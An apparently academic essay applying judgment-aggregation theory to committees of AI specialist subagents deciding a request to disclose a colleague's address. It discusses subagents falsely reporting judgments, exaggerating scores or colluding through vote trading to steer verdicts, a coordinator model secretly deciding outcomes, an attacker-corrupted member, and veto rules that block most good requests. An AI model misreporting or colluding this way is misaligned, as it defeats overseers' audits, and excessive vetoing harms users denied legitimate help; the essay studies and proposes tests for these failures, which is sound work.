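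If none of the specialists changes its mind, the tools request produces another tie. The committee has to reverse its yes to p, its yes to q or its no to r. Each option gets one vote, because Lawfulness rejects p, Harm-avoidance rejects q and Helpfulness favours complying. The committee could vote again on the verdict alone and refuse by two votes to one. But Helpfulness, which accepts both conditions, would then have the deciding vote on which one to give as the reason for refusing.

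The procedure works better if the discussion changes a specialist's answer, but the result depends on which specialist changes. If Lawfulness comes to accept the employee's entitlement, two specialists favour complying, but if Helpfulness comes to share either objection, the assistant refuses. An auditor would need to know whether the specialist changed its answer because it learned something relevant or because it was pressured. The log should therefore include each specialist's original answers, the contradiction and the reason for every revision.

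### Drawing lots or asking a person

The designer could break ties at random. If the program picks one of the three tied judgment sets with equal probability, the assistant complies one time in three. Voting in a random order gives the same odds, and so does picking a specialist at random and copying its answers. Each specialist's answers are equally likely to be adopted, and nobody can control the result by choosing the order.

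But the employee can ask again. If each attempt triggers a new draw, the chance of getting the address rises to 70% after three attempts and 87% after five. The designer could save the first result and reuse it, but the program would then have to recognise a reworded request as the same one. Random tie-breaking is therefore a poor choice for decisions the assistant can't undo, such as disclosing an address.

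A committee could also pass contradictions to a person. *Judgment Operators* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each action proposed by a system of specialised agents and approves it, makes a minimal repair, sends it to a human reviewer or blocks it. A similar gateway in a committee could send a request to a human only when the majority answers conflict. The reviewer would see each specialist's judgment and could look for facts that none of the specialists had, for instance by phoning the colleague.

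How practical this is depends on how many requests reach the reviewer. In the invented example above, at least 51% of the risky and legally doubtful requests produced a contradiction. Reviewers with that much work might start approving requests without reading them closely. Some requests are also too urgent to wait for a reviewer.

### The coordinator as the real decision-maker

Many designs leave the final answer to another language model, as DiscernBench does with its Final Responder. Such a coordinator can weigh the quality of the specialists' arguments, which a vote count leaves out, but it can also ignore them. A coordinator biased toward helpfulness might side with the Helpfulness specialist whenever the committee splits, then write a balanced explanation that mentions every objection. The answer would look like the committee's considered view, even though it might have been the same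 if the specialists had held different opinions.

A designer can limit this power by having ordinary software count the votes and calling on the coordinator only when there is a tie. The coordinator would have to choose one of the tied judgment sets and explain the choice without changing any of the answers. In the request example, it could affect only 6 of the 64 profiles. But the specialists disagree most evenly on these requests, which may be much more common in practice than 6 in 64.

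The gateway in *Judgment Operators* centralises authority by design. It keeps its criteria and examples of past repairs in a separate file that developers can move between models without retraining. Repair knowledge learned with one model raised task success by 13 to 20 percentage points in five other model families. A single checkpoint also prevents violations from multiplying as the number of agents grows. But whoever writes the file controls the decisions, so an auditor would learn more from reading it than from the specialists' instructions.

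### Arbitrary or merely fixed?

All these methods make the committee consistent, but the same three opinions can still lead to either verdict, so a critic could fairly say that the committee only appears to have a coherent view. Dietrich notes that one might regard any dependence on how a problem is framed as arbitrary. By that standard, the committee's refusal is arbitrary if moving a question down the list turns it into compliance, even if the program applies its rule perfectly.

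The usual reply is that a rule can be legitimate without being the only reasonable one. Courts follow precedent even though the cases could have come up in a different order. List argues that letting earlier answers bind later ones makes sense when the earlier questions are logically more basic, when the law requires it, or when breaking a commitment would be costly or damage the group's credibility. If the designer publishes the order and applies it to everyone, people can predict the outcome and object to the rule itself.

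This is a good defence of a rule that someone chose for a reason. A designer might vote on p and q first because the assistant needs to justify its decisions, or break ties in favour of refusing because the assistant can't take back an address it has disclosed. The defence is much weaker if the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to order a list. Publishing such a rule makes it predictable but doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it.

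Even a well-chosen voting order affects how hard cases are decided. In the request example, the assistant complies in 16 of the 64 profiles if p and q come first, but in only 10 if r does. More than a third of the 16 approvals therefore depend on the order. A designer should choose between the two orders by comparing the harm of wrongful approvals with that of wrongful refusals, as with the choice between premise voting and verdict voting.

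### Testing for hidden arbitrariness

An assessor can test whether the order of the questions matters, with little computation, by saving the specialists' answers to a sample of requests and recombining them in every possible order. Three questions have six possible orders. If the majority answers are consistent, every order should give the same result, so any difference points to a programming error. If they conflict, the assessor should record whether the verdict changes or only the reason for it.

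A separate test is to ask the specialists themselves the questions in a different order. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) explains how the order in which someone considers background questions can change their answer to the main one. In one of List's examples, a person is inclined to accept both that young people should be free to plan their own lives and that compulsory national service reduces crime. The person ends up opposing or supporting national service depending on which argument comes first. A specialist built on a language model could be just as sensitive to order, and reordering its saved answers wouldn't reveal this.

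To test the tie-breaker, the assessor can replace it with one that favours the opposite verdict. The share of requests that switch between compliance and refusal shows how often the tie-breaker decides what the assistant does. To test a coordinating model, the assessor can swap in a different model while keeping the specialists' answers the same, then restore the original and change the answers. If the verdict usually changes when the coordinator is swapped but rarely when the specialists' answers are changed, the coordinator is making the decisions.

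The last test is to split and merge questions, as with premise voting. For a rule based on distances, the assessor should also ask one of p, q and r twice, trying each in turn, because each repetition favours a different outcome. If a verdict changes, the developer should be able to say why the original set of questions was the right one.

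## Whether a specialist gains by misreporting

Every rule described so far treats the specialists' answers as truthful. The central-bank chair influenced the board by choosing its questions, but a specialist can also change the outcome by answering falsely. In the tools request, premise voting leads the assistant to hand over the address because majorities accept the employee's entitlement (p) and the risk (q). Harm-avoidance accepts the entitlement and favours refusing only because of the risk. If it falsely denies the entitlement as well, p loses its majority and the assistant refuses.

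| | p: entitled? | q: risk acceptable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | yes | yes | |
| Lawfulness | no | yes | |
| Harm-avoidance, truthful | yes | no | |
| Harm-avoidance, false | **no** | no | |
| Majority with the truthful answers | yes | yes | comply |
| Majority with the false answer | **no** | yes | refuse |

If Lawfulness also falsely denies q, the committee refuses on both grounds. No voting order could produce that result from truthful answers. The committee's log then shows two failed conditions, although for each condition, two of the three specialists think it holds.

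### Opportunity and incentive

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish between having an opportunity to manipulate and having a reason to. A member can *manipulate* a rule on a question if the committee's answer differs from the member's own, but would match it if the member submitted a different judgment set. A rule is *non-manipulable* if no member can ever do this on any question. It is *strategy-proof* if no member ever prefers the result of a misreport to the result of answering truthfully:

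F(J₁, …, Jᵢ, …, Jₙ) ≿ᵢ F(J₁, …, Jᵢ*, …, Jₙ)

Here Jᵢ is member i's true judgment set, Jᵢ* is any other set it could submit, and ≿ᵢ means that i likes the first result at least as much as the second. Unlike non-manipulability, which depends only on the rule, strategy-proofness also depends on the members' preferences.

A specialist can have a reason to lie without having an opportunity to manipulate, because a person can believe something without wanting the group to believe it. Dietrich and List imagine a panel member who owns an oil company and is convinced that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. If taxes on emissions will rise only if the panel agrees, the owner would prefer that the panel disagree. Even a dictatorship isn't strategy-proof for such a person. If the owner alone decided the panel's answers, the owner would have no opportunity to manipulate in the technical sense,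 since the panel would always adopt whatever the owner submitted, but would still have a reason to lie.

Dietrich and List prove that the two properties coincide if members have *closeness-respecting* preferences. A member has such preferences if, whenever one result matches its judgments on every question where a second result does, it likes the first at least as much as the second. This holds for a specialist whose only goal is for the committee to reach correct judgments and that trusts its own. A Helpfulness subagent that gains whenever the assistant complies is more like the oil owner.

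### Which rules leave no opening

A rule that accepts every profile is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and *monotonicity*. Monotonicity means that extra support for an answer never causes the committee to drop it.

If independence fails, there are two profiles in which the committee answers some question differently, even though each member's answer to that question is the same in both. If we turn the first profile into the second by replacing one member's judgment set at a time, the committee's answer must change at some step, although the member whose set was replaced still answers the question the same way. The committee disagrees with that member either before or after the step, and in that case the member gains by submitting the other set. If monotonicity fails, a member who rejects an answer can sometimes defeat it by claiming to support it. When both conditions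 hold, only a member's answer to the question itself can affect the result, and a false answer can only push the result away from the member's true one.

All the voting orders and compromise rules from the previous section give up independence, so each can be manipulated at some profile. Suppose the committee votes on r, then p, then q in the tools request. If every specialist answers truthfully, the committee refuses, accepts p and has to reject q. If Helpfulness falsely denies p, the committee rejects p and can accept q, so Helpfulness can change the reason for the refusal but not the refusal itself.

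Independence also ruled out most consistent rules earlier, so a second impossibility theorem follows. The theorem adds *responsiveness*, which requires that the committee accept each answer in at least one profile and reject it in another. Dietrich and List show that on a large class of agendas, only dictatorships are responsive, non-manipulable and always consistent and complete. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s is the counterpart for elections with three or more possible winners. It shows that any rule that always picks one winner without using chance is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

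In Dietrich and List's version of such an agenda, the members also vote on the rule that links the premises to the conclusion, and only dictatorships qualify. In the request example, the specialists don't vote on the designer's rule, so a few other rules qualify too. A responsive, monotonic and independent rule must respect unanimity, because if the committee accepts p in some profile and the remaining members switch to yes one by one, the committee still accepts p. The rules that qualify are therefore the seven derived earlier, four of which aren't dictatorships. The designer can have a consistent committee that gives several specialists a say and none of them an opportunity to manipulate, but each of those specialists can then block any request.

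Verdict voting avoids this by leaving p and q unanswered. Since Harm-avoidance already votes against complying, it has no stronger vote to cast.

### Members who care about reasons and members who care about results

Premise voting offers more limited protection. Dietrich and List call members *reason-oriented* if they care only whether the committee's answers to the premises match their own, and *outcome-oriented* if they care only whether its verdict matches theirs. Premise voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members because the committee decides each premise by an ordinary majority vote. A reason-oriented Harm-avoidance wouldn't deny p, since that would make the committee wrong about the employee's entitlement and could set a precedent for later requests.

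Outcome-oriented members do best by answering both premises according to the verdict they want. A specialist that favours complying says yes to both, and one that favours refusing says no to both. They don't need to know how the others will vote, because this strategy never produces a worse verdict for them than telling the truth, and sometimes produces a better one. But if everyone follows it, each vote on a premise is in effect a vote on r, and premise voting reaches the same verdict as verdict voting. Dietrich and List call the two procedures strategically equivalent for such members.

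A designer who adopts premise voting to avoid refusing too many good requests may therefore not get that benefit. In the earlier example with members who are right 70% of the time, misreporting lowers the share of good requests granted from 61.5% to 48.5%, the same as under verdict voting. It also makes the record of reasons unreliable, and a reliable record was the other argument for voting on premises. In this respect strategic premise voting is worse than verdict voting, which doesn't produce a misleading record.

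Under premise voting, a specialist can change the verdict by misreporting in 6 of the 64 profiles. These are the six in which majority votes contradict each other, because they are the only ones where the two procedures disagree. Dividing the committee by value makes such profiles much more common than 6 in 64.

### Exaggerated scores

A specialist can also manipulate the outcome by exaggerating a numerical score. Suppose three specialists rate a request from 0 to 10, and the assistant complies if the average is above 5.5. If they report their true ratings of 4, 5 and 9, the average is 6 and the assistant complies. If the first specialist reports 0 instead of 4, the average falls to 4.67 and the assistant refuses.

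The median is 5 in both cases. The low scorer could only raise it, by reporting a number above 5, and the high scorer could only lower it, by reporting a number below 5. The median already matches the middle scorer's true score. However, switching from the average to the median changes the outcome of truthful reporting from compliance to refusal.

If every specialist exaggerates, averaging the reports leads to the same decision as taking the median of the true ratings. Suppose each of three specialists reports 10 if its true rating is above 5.5 and 0 otherwise. The average is 6.67 if two report 10 and 3.33 if only one does, so the assistant complies only when at least two specialists favour complying. The median of the true ratings is above 5.5 in the same cases. The average reflects how strongly each specialist favours or opposes complying only if the specialists report honestly.

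In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to judgments with many possible values. Here a member manipulates a rule if a misreport moves the committee's value towards the member's own. Their Theorem 2 shows that a non-manipulable rule that accepts every profile must meet two conditions from their consistency theorem. The first is independence, and the second is that the result stays the same when a member switches to the committee's value. Unlike the average, the median meets both, as do the other *quantile rules*, which always pick the value at a fixed position in the ordered list, such as the lowest.

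It follows directly that when a constraint links three or more variables, no rule can be non-manipulable and also meet the consistency theorem's other four conditions: universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality (Theorem 3). The rule that requires every specialist to say yes avoids this result because it violates pairwise neutrality. Under that rule, one specialist who rejects everything overrides two who accept everything, but one who accepts everything can't override two who reject everything.

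Taking medians only for the premises and calculating the rest protects the premises from misreporting, but not the conclusion. In the economic example, this method gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, well below Expert 2's estimate of 3,393 billion. If Expert 2 reports productivity as 116,000 euros instead of the 87,000 it believes, the median rises from 106,000 to 116,000 and the calculated GDP rises to 3,016 billion, closer to Expert 2's estimate. It achieves this by overstating productivity, the one quantity it thinks the others have overestimated. A specialist could do the same with the likelihood and severity of a harm.

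### Do subagents have anything to gain?

All this assumes that a specialist prefers some outcomes to others, which may seem a strange assumption about a component of a program. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) raise the corresponding objection for moral theories. People who let moral theories vote needn't worry about misreported rankings, because they already know how each theory ranks the options. By this reasoning, susceptibility to strategic voting is no reason to reject a rule for combining values.

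This is a good reply if the designer can calculate a specialist's answer directly from the value it represents. If Lawfulness were a fixed table of permissions, its "report" would be an entry in the table. But when a specialist is a trained model, the designer has only its outputs, and training may have shaped those outputs to produce particular outcomes. This can happen even if the model has no interests in any deeper sense, as long as it received more reward for some reports than for others.

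Suppose Harm-avoidance accepts p and rejects q, and all 16 combinations of the other two specialists' judgment sets are equally likely. Under premise voting, the assistant complies in three of these combinations if Harm-avoidance answers truthfully, but in only one if it falsely rejects p as well. If training rewards Harm-avoidance when the assistant refuses, the false answer earns more reward on average and never less.

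Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, observed tactical voting of this kind in a small simulation. Two subagents, one for utilitarianism and one for a rule-based theory, voted on what to do about a runaway trolley. Each had a budget of votes to spend for or against the available actions, and its votes were weighted by the designers' confidence in its theory. Reinforcement learning trained each subagent to get the outcomes that were best under its theory.

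When there was only one decision to make, both subagents learned to spend their whole budget regardless of the stakes. The theory with more weight always won, whether the trolley threatened a few people or many. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, which the rule-based theory strongly opposed; let the trolley hit a crowd, which utilitarianism opposed; or divert it towards two people as a compromise. Apart from minor artefacts, the subagents never chose the compromise, because a theory with even slightly more weight could impose its favourite option.

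Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative removes the incentive by calculating the votes. For each theory, the system learns to predict how good each action's results would be by that theory's standards, then converts these predictions into votes on a common scale. The theories have no separate voting policy that could learn to exaggerate. With calculated votes, the system did choose the compromise when the theories had similar weights.

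The evaluators and modifiers in an Automated Parliament differ in the same way. Ouwerx and colleagues propose training the evaluators on answers that people have already scored, so an evaluator gains nothing from the parliament's final choice. The modifiers get a bonus for winning, and although they can't alter the scores, they can write answers that influence them. Ouwerx and colleagues worry, for example, that a modifier might insert a sentence calling the previous answer immoral and recommending its preferred answer instead.

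### Prompted and trained specialists

A subagent specialized only by a prompt to judge whether requests are lawful has no reward tied to the final verdict. It may make mistakes, but there is no particular reason for them to favour one side. The wording of the prompt could change this. A capable model told to "make sure nobody comes to harm", rather than to "report whether the risk is acceptable", has a goal beyond reporting and might slant its answers to achieve it.

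Some evidence suggests that stating an incentive is enough to change a model's behaviour. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told language models their private payoff for making a query rather than relying on local information. GPT-5.6 Sol relied on local information whenever the payoff was just below the level at which a query became worthwhile, and made the query whenever it was just above. The experiment tested whether models would seek information, not whether they would misreport it, but it suggests that designers shouldn't mention the rewards for particular verdicts in a specialist's prompt.

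Training on outcomes can also affect what a specialist says before the vote. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with Avalon, a game in which players vote on whether to approve a proposed team. Researchers rewarded an agent when its message led enough of the other players to approve or reject the team as intended, and the agents got better at this in all five model families tested. A strategy-proof voting rule wouldn't prevent this, because it only removes the incentive to cast a false vote. If specialists discuss a request before voting, one that favors refusal can vote honestly and still mislead the others about the facts.

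A report can also mislead by being vague. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that an adviser whose interests partly conflict with the listener's will communicate only in broad categories. It also cites later work in which advisers trained by reinforcement learning became less informative as the conflict grew. A specialist trained on outcomes might similarly stop distinguishing between moderate risks and rate them all as severe.

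The obvious remedy is to reward specialists for accurate answers instead of favourable verdicts, which makes them what Dietrich and List call reason-oriented. This is practical for p, because lawyers can check whether the policy allows a lookup. It is harder for q, because q is partly a value judgment and whoever writes the reference answers decides what counts as an honest report.

### Knowledge of the other votes

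Hiding the specialists' votes from each other doesn't prevent manipulation under premise voting, because an outcome-oriented specialist can answer no to everything without knowing anything about the others. Exaggerating a score also takes little knowledge of the other votes. Manipulating a rule that ranks several options depends more on that knowledge.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in committees of 5 to 21 members. Each network received its own preferences but only partial information about the other voters', such as how many ranked each option first. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count, which awards points according to an option's place in each ranking. They had much less success with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with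 the fewest first places, although a voter with full information could often profit from manipulating it. Overall, the most resistant rules were Minimax and Split Cycle, both of which choose the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes whenever one exists.

Ecoffet and Lehman found that ignorance can also help during training. When they trained the subagents against randomly chosen opponents, so that neither knew which theory it was facing, the subagents sometimes accepted the compromise. But it may be hard to keep specialists ignorant of each other when they work together on thousands of requests, because training can teach Harm-avoidance how Lawfulness usually votes even if it never sees those votes.

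### Coalitions and corrupted members

Strategy-proofness protects only against members acting alone. Suppose the specialists in the tools request are reason-oriented, but Harm-avoidance cares much more about q than p, and Lawfulness cares much more about p than q. Under premise voting, neither can gain by lying alone, because Harm-avoidance, for example, can't get the committee to reject q by denying p. But if the two agree to vote against both p and q, both conditions fail and each specialist gets the answer it cares about most. Politicians call this vote trading. Subagents could learn it if developers trained them together and rewarded them for joint success, and copies of one model might do it without communicating if they all reasoned the same way.

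A corrupted specialist raises a different problem. It may have any aim, including one given to it by an attacker, so the main concern is how much damage one member can do. Suppose the two honest specialists rate a request 4 and 5 on the ten-point scale. The corrupted one can move the average anywhere from 3 to 6.33, and so decide whether the assistant complies. It can move the median only between 4 and 5, so the assistant still refuses. If the rule is that every specialist must approve, a corrupted one can block good requests but can't force the assistant to grant bad ones.

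These limits again apply only to votes. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) had language models work out the facts of a story from separate pieces of evidence, and in some runs assigned one of them to deceive the rest. Groups without a deceiver combined their evidence well, but a deceiver reduced the number of correct votes among the other members. Discussion didn't reliably correct the false information, and instead reinforced whichever conclusion the first round of shared evidence had favored. A robust voting rule won't help much if the specialists all rely on a corrupted member for some of the facts.

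### Testing for misreporting

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for strategic voting in elections. A program gives a language model its preferences, everyone else's votes and the voting rule. The program then works out the result of every vote the model could cast, which shows whether a misreport would help and which one would help most. An assessor can therefore distinguish a successful manipulation from a failed attempt and from a false vote cast when no manipulation was possible. The full design has 600 elections and four kinds of prompt, which encourage sincere, strategic, civic-minded or expert voting. The paper gives reference scores for the test but doesn't yet report how language models perform on it.

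The same method is easy to apply to the request example, where each specialist has only four judgment sets to choose from. It is harder to find out what a specialist would say if it were honest, because the assessor can't assign it a judgment the way the election test assigns preferences. The assessor could instead ask for its answers to p and q under different descriptions of the voting rule. An honest specialist's answers shouldn't depend on whether the committee will count its premises or only its verdict. If Harm-avoidance denies p more often when it expects premise voting, it is probably misreporting.

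This comparison would miss a habit that training has built into every answer. To detect such a habit, the assessor can keep the facts about entitlement the same and vary only the danger. For example, the same policy might clearly permit the lookup in two versions of a request, only one of which mentions an old harassment complaint. If Harm-avoidance accepts p in the safe version but denies it in the dangerous one, the danger is affecting its answer about entitlement. The cause could be ordinary confusion between the two questions, so the assessor should repeat the test on a copy of the model saved before it was trained on outcomes. If the effect appears only after that training, the rewards are the likely cause.

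## Vetoes, defaults and paralysis

If a committee acts only when every specialist agrees, no specialist gains by misreporting, but any one of them can block a request. How much the committee gets done depends on how often its members object and what the program does when they disagree.

### Two kinds of unanimity

Requiring unanimity could mean either of two rules. Under an *open* rule, the committee accepts an answer, whether yes or no, only if every specialist gives it, and otherwise takes no position. In symbols, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J₁ ∩ … ∩ Jₙ. Under a *default-no* rule, the committee says yes if every specialist says yes, and no otherwise. In the tools request, the specialists split on all three questions.

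| | p: entitled? | q: risk acceptable? | r: comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists saying yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Open rule | no position | no position | no position |
| Default-no rule | no | no | no |

The default-no rule answers every question, and a two-line proof shows that its answers always fit the designer's rule, r ↔ (p ∧ q):

1. The committee accepts r exactly when every specialist accepts r, which means that every specialist accepts both p and q.
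2. Every specialist accepts both p and q exactly when the committee accepts both.

The open rule is also consistent. It adopts only answers that are in every specialist's judgment set, so any contradiction among them would also be in each of those sets.

The two-line proof depends on the word "and", so it fails if the designer adds the emergency exception. Suppose all three specialists accept the entitlement and favour complying, but one cites the low risk and the other two cite the emergency. Under the default-no rule, the committee then accepts the request while denying both that the risk is acceptable and that there is an emergency, which is a contradiction. Under the open rule, it accepts the entitlement and the request and leaves the other two questions open.

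In the original example, the default-no rule leads to compliance in only 1 of the 64 profiles. The open rule leads to compliance in the same profile, refusal in 27 and no verdict in 36. In 24 of those 36, it leaves every proposition open. The program still has to act, and if it refuses whenever r is open, the two rules lead to the same action in every profile but leave different records. An open p invites someone to settle whether staff may look up addresses, whereas a no looks like a finding that they may not.

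### Why open questions lead to vetoes

Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, blames the dictatorship theorems on the requirement that a group answer every question, which he considers unnatural. His own theorem lets both the members and the group abstain. It keeps these conditions:

- The rule works for every profile of consistent judgment sets that include whatever follows from them.
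- The group accepts anything that all its members accept.
- The group's judgments are consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- The group's answer to a question depends only on who accepts and who rejects that proposition.
- For every proposition that isn't trivially true or false, the agenda contains another that is logically independent of it.

Under these conditions there is always a smallest group whose members, when they agree, can make the committee accept anything.

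Three specialists are enough to show the main step of the proof. Suppose that Helpfulness and Harm-avoidance can jointly settle any question, and so can Helpfulness and Lawfulness. Suppose also that only Helpfulness accepts some proposition x. Take an unrelated proposition y, such as that the office closes early on Fridays, which Harm-avoidance accepts and Lawfulness rejects. Helpfulness and Harm-avoidance both accept "x or y", and Helpfulness and Lawfulness both accept "x or not y", so the committee accepts both statements, which together imply x. Since opinions about y can't affect the answer on x, Helpfulness can settle x alone. If every pair of specialists had this power, each specialist would have it alone, and two of them could force the committee to contradict itself.

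Gärdenfors's theorem requires an infinite agenda, and it allows the committee to accept more than the smallest group agrees on. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, remove both limitations. Their main theorem places four conditions on the rule:

- universal domain
- independence
- respect for unanimity, in the sense that if all members submit the same judgment set, the committee adopts it
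- *deductive closure*, which means accepting every answer on the agenda that follows from the answers already accepted

It also places two conditions on the agenda:

- The agenda is totally blocked, as it is when members rank three options.
- Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if an even number of its answers are replaced by their opposites.

The only rules that then remain are *oligarchies*, under which the committee accepts exactly what everyone in a fixed group accepts. Each member of the group can keep any question open. If the rule must also treat all members equally, the group is the whole committee, and if the rule must answer every question, the group is one dictator. Dietrich and List don't need to assume that the committee is consistent, because its consistency follows from the other conditions. They also prove that, with three or more members, other rules become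 possible if either agenda condition fails. They conclude that leaving questions open "does not lead very far" as an escape from dictatorship.

Dokow and Holzman (2010) independently reached closely related results in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*. They found that the agendas that force dictatorship when everyone must answer force oligarchy when abstaining is allowed. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010), they explain that the second agenda condition rules out constraints that concern only whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. On agendas with such constraints, a committee can avoid oligarchy by accepting whatever an odd number of members accept. They call this exception narrow and unattractive, and an extra vote for a request can indeed cause the committee to refuse it under that rule.

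The request example meets the second agenda condition but isn't totally blocked. For such agendas, Dietrich and List have another theorem, which replaces independence with systematicity, the requirement that a committee apply the same standard to every answer. A committee that meets this requirement must still be an oligarchy, even if it may leave questions open. A designer who sets different standards for yes and no, as in the default-no rule, has more freedom. The emergency exception removes this freedom by making the agenda totally blocked.

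A designer might accept a rare contradiction in exchange for weaker vetoes. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) shows that this gains little if the committee uses the same voting rule for p, q and "p and q". If members vote at random on p and q, and the rule's answer on "p and q" almost always matches its separate answers on p and q, then the rule must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same answer. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the committee grows, but it assumes random votes, and specialists who tend to object on particular grounds don't vote at random.

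Dropping respect for unanimity doesn't help either. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) states that if the same rule decides all three questions and must preserve the "and", it is either an oligarchy or ignores the votes.

### The arithmetic of paralysis

Suppose that each specialist approves 90% of the actions the assistant should take, and that their mistaken objections are independent. If each of n specialists has a veto, the share of good actions that pass is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% with five specialists and 35% with ten. For a committee of ten to pass 90% of good actions, each specialist would have to approve about 99% of them.

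These figures change if the specialists tend to object to the same actions. In a simple model, all of them share a single judgment with probability c and judge independently otherwise. The correlation between any two specialists is then c, and the share of good actions that pass is

0.9c + (1 − c)0.9ⁿ

| Mistaken objections | Five vetoes | Ten vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 50% | 0% |
| Independent | 59% | 35% |
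| Correlation of 0.3 | 68% | 51% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 78% | 68% |
| Always coincide | 90% | 90% |

The first row comes from outside the model. It describes specialists who each object to a different tenth of the good actions, so ten of them together block every good action. A committee divided by value could come close to this case, because a harm specialist and a legal specialist raise different false alarms. Copies of one AI model with different prompts would probably fall nearer the bottom of the table.

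When specialists' errors are correlated, the committee blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more bad actions through. Suppose each of five specialists misses half of the bad actions. If their misses are independent, only 3% of bad actions get past all five. With a correlation of 0.6, 31% do. If a committee whose members can each veto approves most requests, an assessor should therefore check whether the members are accurate or tend to make the same errors.

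### When refusing is also wrong

Treating refusal as the safe default assumes that doing nothing violates no value. Suppose a colleague collapses at home during a video call, and the employee asks for the colleague's address to give to the ambulance crew. Harm-avoidance objects to withholding it, while Lawfulness objects to disclosing it because the policy has no exception for emergencies. If each specialist can veto anything that violates its value, the committee has no option left. If specialists can veto only disclosures, Lawfulness can block this one, and the committee withholds the address because a refusal needs no approval.

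The designer can't solve this by making yes the default. Nehring and Puppe prove that a default is workable for two or more veto-holders only if no minimally inconsistent set contains two of the default answers. In the request example, {p, q, ¬r} contains both p and q, so a default of yes to everything fails this test. Under that default, if one specialist accepts only p and the others accept only q, the committee accepts both conditions even though everyone rejects complying. A default of no to everything passes the test.

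Two verdicts can also require opposite defaults. Under the earlier rule that adds an alert when every condition fails, the verdict to comply requires each condition to default to no, while the verdict to alert requires each to default to yes. By Nehring and Puppe's theorem, only dictatorships are then possible.

A third option is often a better default than yes or no. The assistant could give the address directly to the emergency operator without showing it to the employee. In the earlier example with four options, all three specialists ranked asking the colleague for permission above refusing. They agreed on no other pair, so under the open rule this is the committee's whole ranking. A program that refuses whenever the ranking is incomplete would choose the only option the committee has ruled out.

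### What a veto-holder can extract

The default also determines which subagent has bargaining power. Suppose the assistant can attach up to ten safeguards to a disclosure, such as notifying the colleague or recording the reason. The helpfulness subagent prefers fewer safeguards, but it prefers any disclosure to a refusal. The harm-avoidance subagent prefers more safeguards, and it prefers disclosure to refusal once there are at least three.

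If the committee votes once on a fixed proposal with three safeguards, Harm-avoidance has no reason to block it. But if the assistant revises rejected proposals and resubmits them, Harm-avoidance can keep blocking them until one includes all ten safeguards. Helpfulness has no leverage to stop this, because it prefers even a disclosure with ten safeguards to the default. If the default were disclosing the address without safeguards, Harm-avoidance would need Helpfulness's consent to add even one.

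A rule that gives a specialist no reason to misreport its view of a single proposal can still reward it for rejecting proposals it finds acceptable. A designer can limit this by having a separate component draft a fixed set of versions before any specialist sees them. Vetoes over a series of requests raise further problems, even when no specialist bargains.

### Weakening the veto

The most familiar remedy is a supermajority. Endriss gives the threshold that keeps a committee consistent when the same quota applies to every answer. If the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has k answers, each answer needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. This works for the same reason as Nehring's threshold on conditions. If all k answers passed, at least one member would have accepted them all, which no consistent member can do.

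The request example has k = 3, so the quota is more than two-thirds of the specialists, which is all three in a committee of three, four in a committee of five, and seven in a committee of ten. Adding a third condition, as in the farewell-card request, raises k to 4 and the quota for a committee of ten to eight.

This is consistent with the oligarchy theorem, even though nobody in a committee of ten has a veto, because the committee no longer accepts everything that follows from its own judgments. Suppose four members accept both p and q, three accept only p and three accept only q. Seven members accept each condition, so the committee accepts both. But only four favour complying and six favour refusing, so it takes no position on r. If the software then derives r from p and q, the committee is back to premise voting, with a higher threshold.

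The designer could instead reserve vetoes for severe violations and settle other objections by majority vote. Suppose each specialist wrongly objects to 10% of good actions but wrongly labels only 1% of good actions as severe violations. The table compares the rules, assuming that the committee votes only on whether to act and that the specialists' errors are independent.

| Good actions that pass | Five specialists | Ten specialists |
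|---|---|---|
| Any objection blocks | 59% | 35% |
| More than two-thirds must approve | 92% | 99% |
| Severe objections block, majority decides the rest | 94% | 90% |

The supermajority does well on good actions, but it discards a lone objection even when only one specialist is competent to see the danger. A veto for severe violations lets that specialist block the action. However, a specialist about to lose a vote can label its objection severe, just as it could exaggerate a score. The designer can require each severe objection to name a listed violation, and an assessor can check whether a specialist uses the label more often when it expects to be outvoted.

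Another possibility is to loosen the logical link between reasons and verdict. List and Puppe describe a committee that votes on a claim, on whether a policy should follow if the claim is true, and on the policy itself. If the "if" statement isn't automatically true whenever the claim is false, the committee can decide the policy by simple majority and affirm the other two propositions only with three-quarters support. Its judgments are then always consistent, and with five or more members nobody has a veto. In the request example, however, this would mean giving up the rule that the assistant complies only if both conditions hold. The committee could find that the conditions weren't met and hand over the address anyway.

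A time limit on vetoes mostly changes the default from blocking an action to allowing it. If an objection lapses after an hour unless a person confirms it, anyone who can keep the reviewer busy for an hour can get the address. When the objection lapses, the system could instead take a milder action, such as forwarding the employee's message. A time limit makes more sense in the ambulance case, where the delay itself causes the harm.

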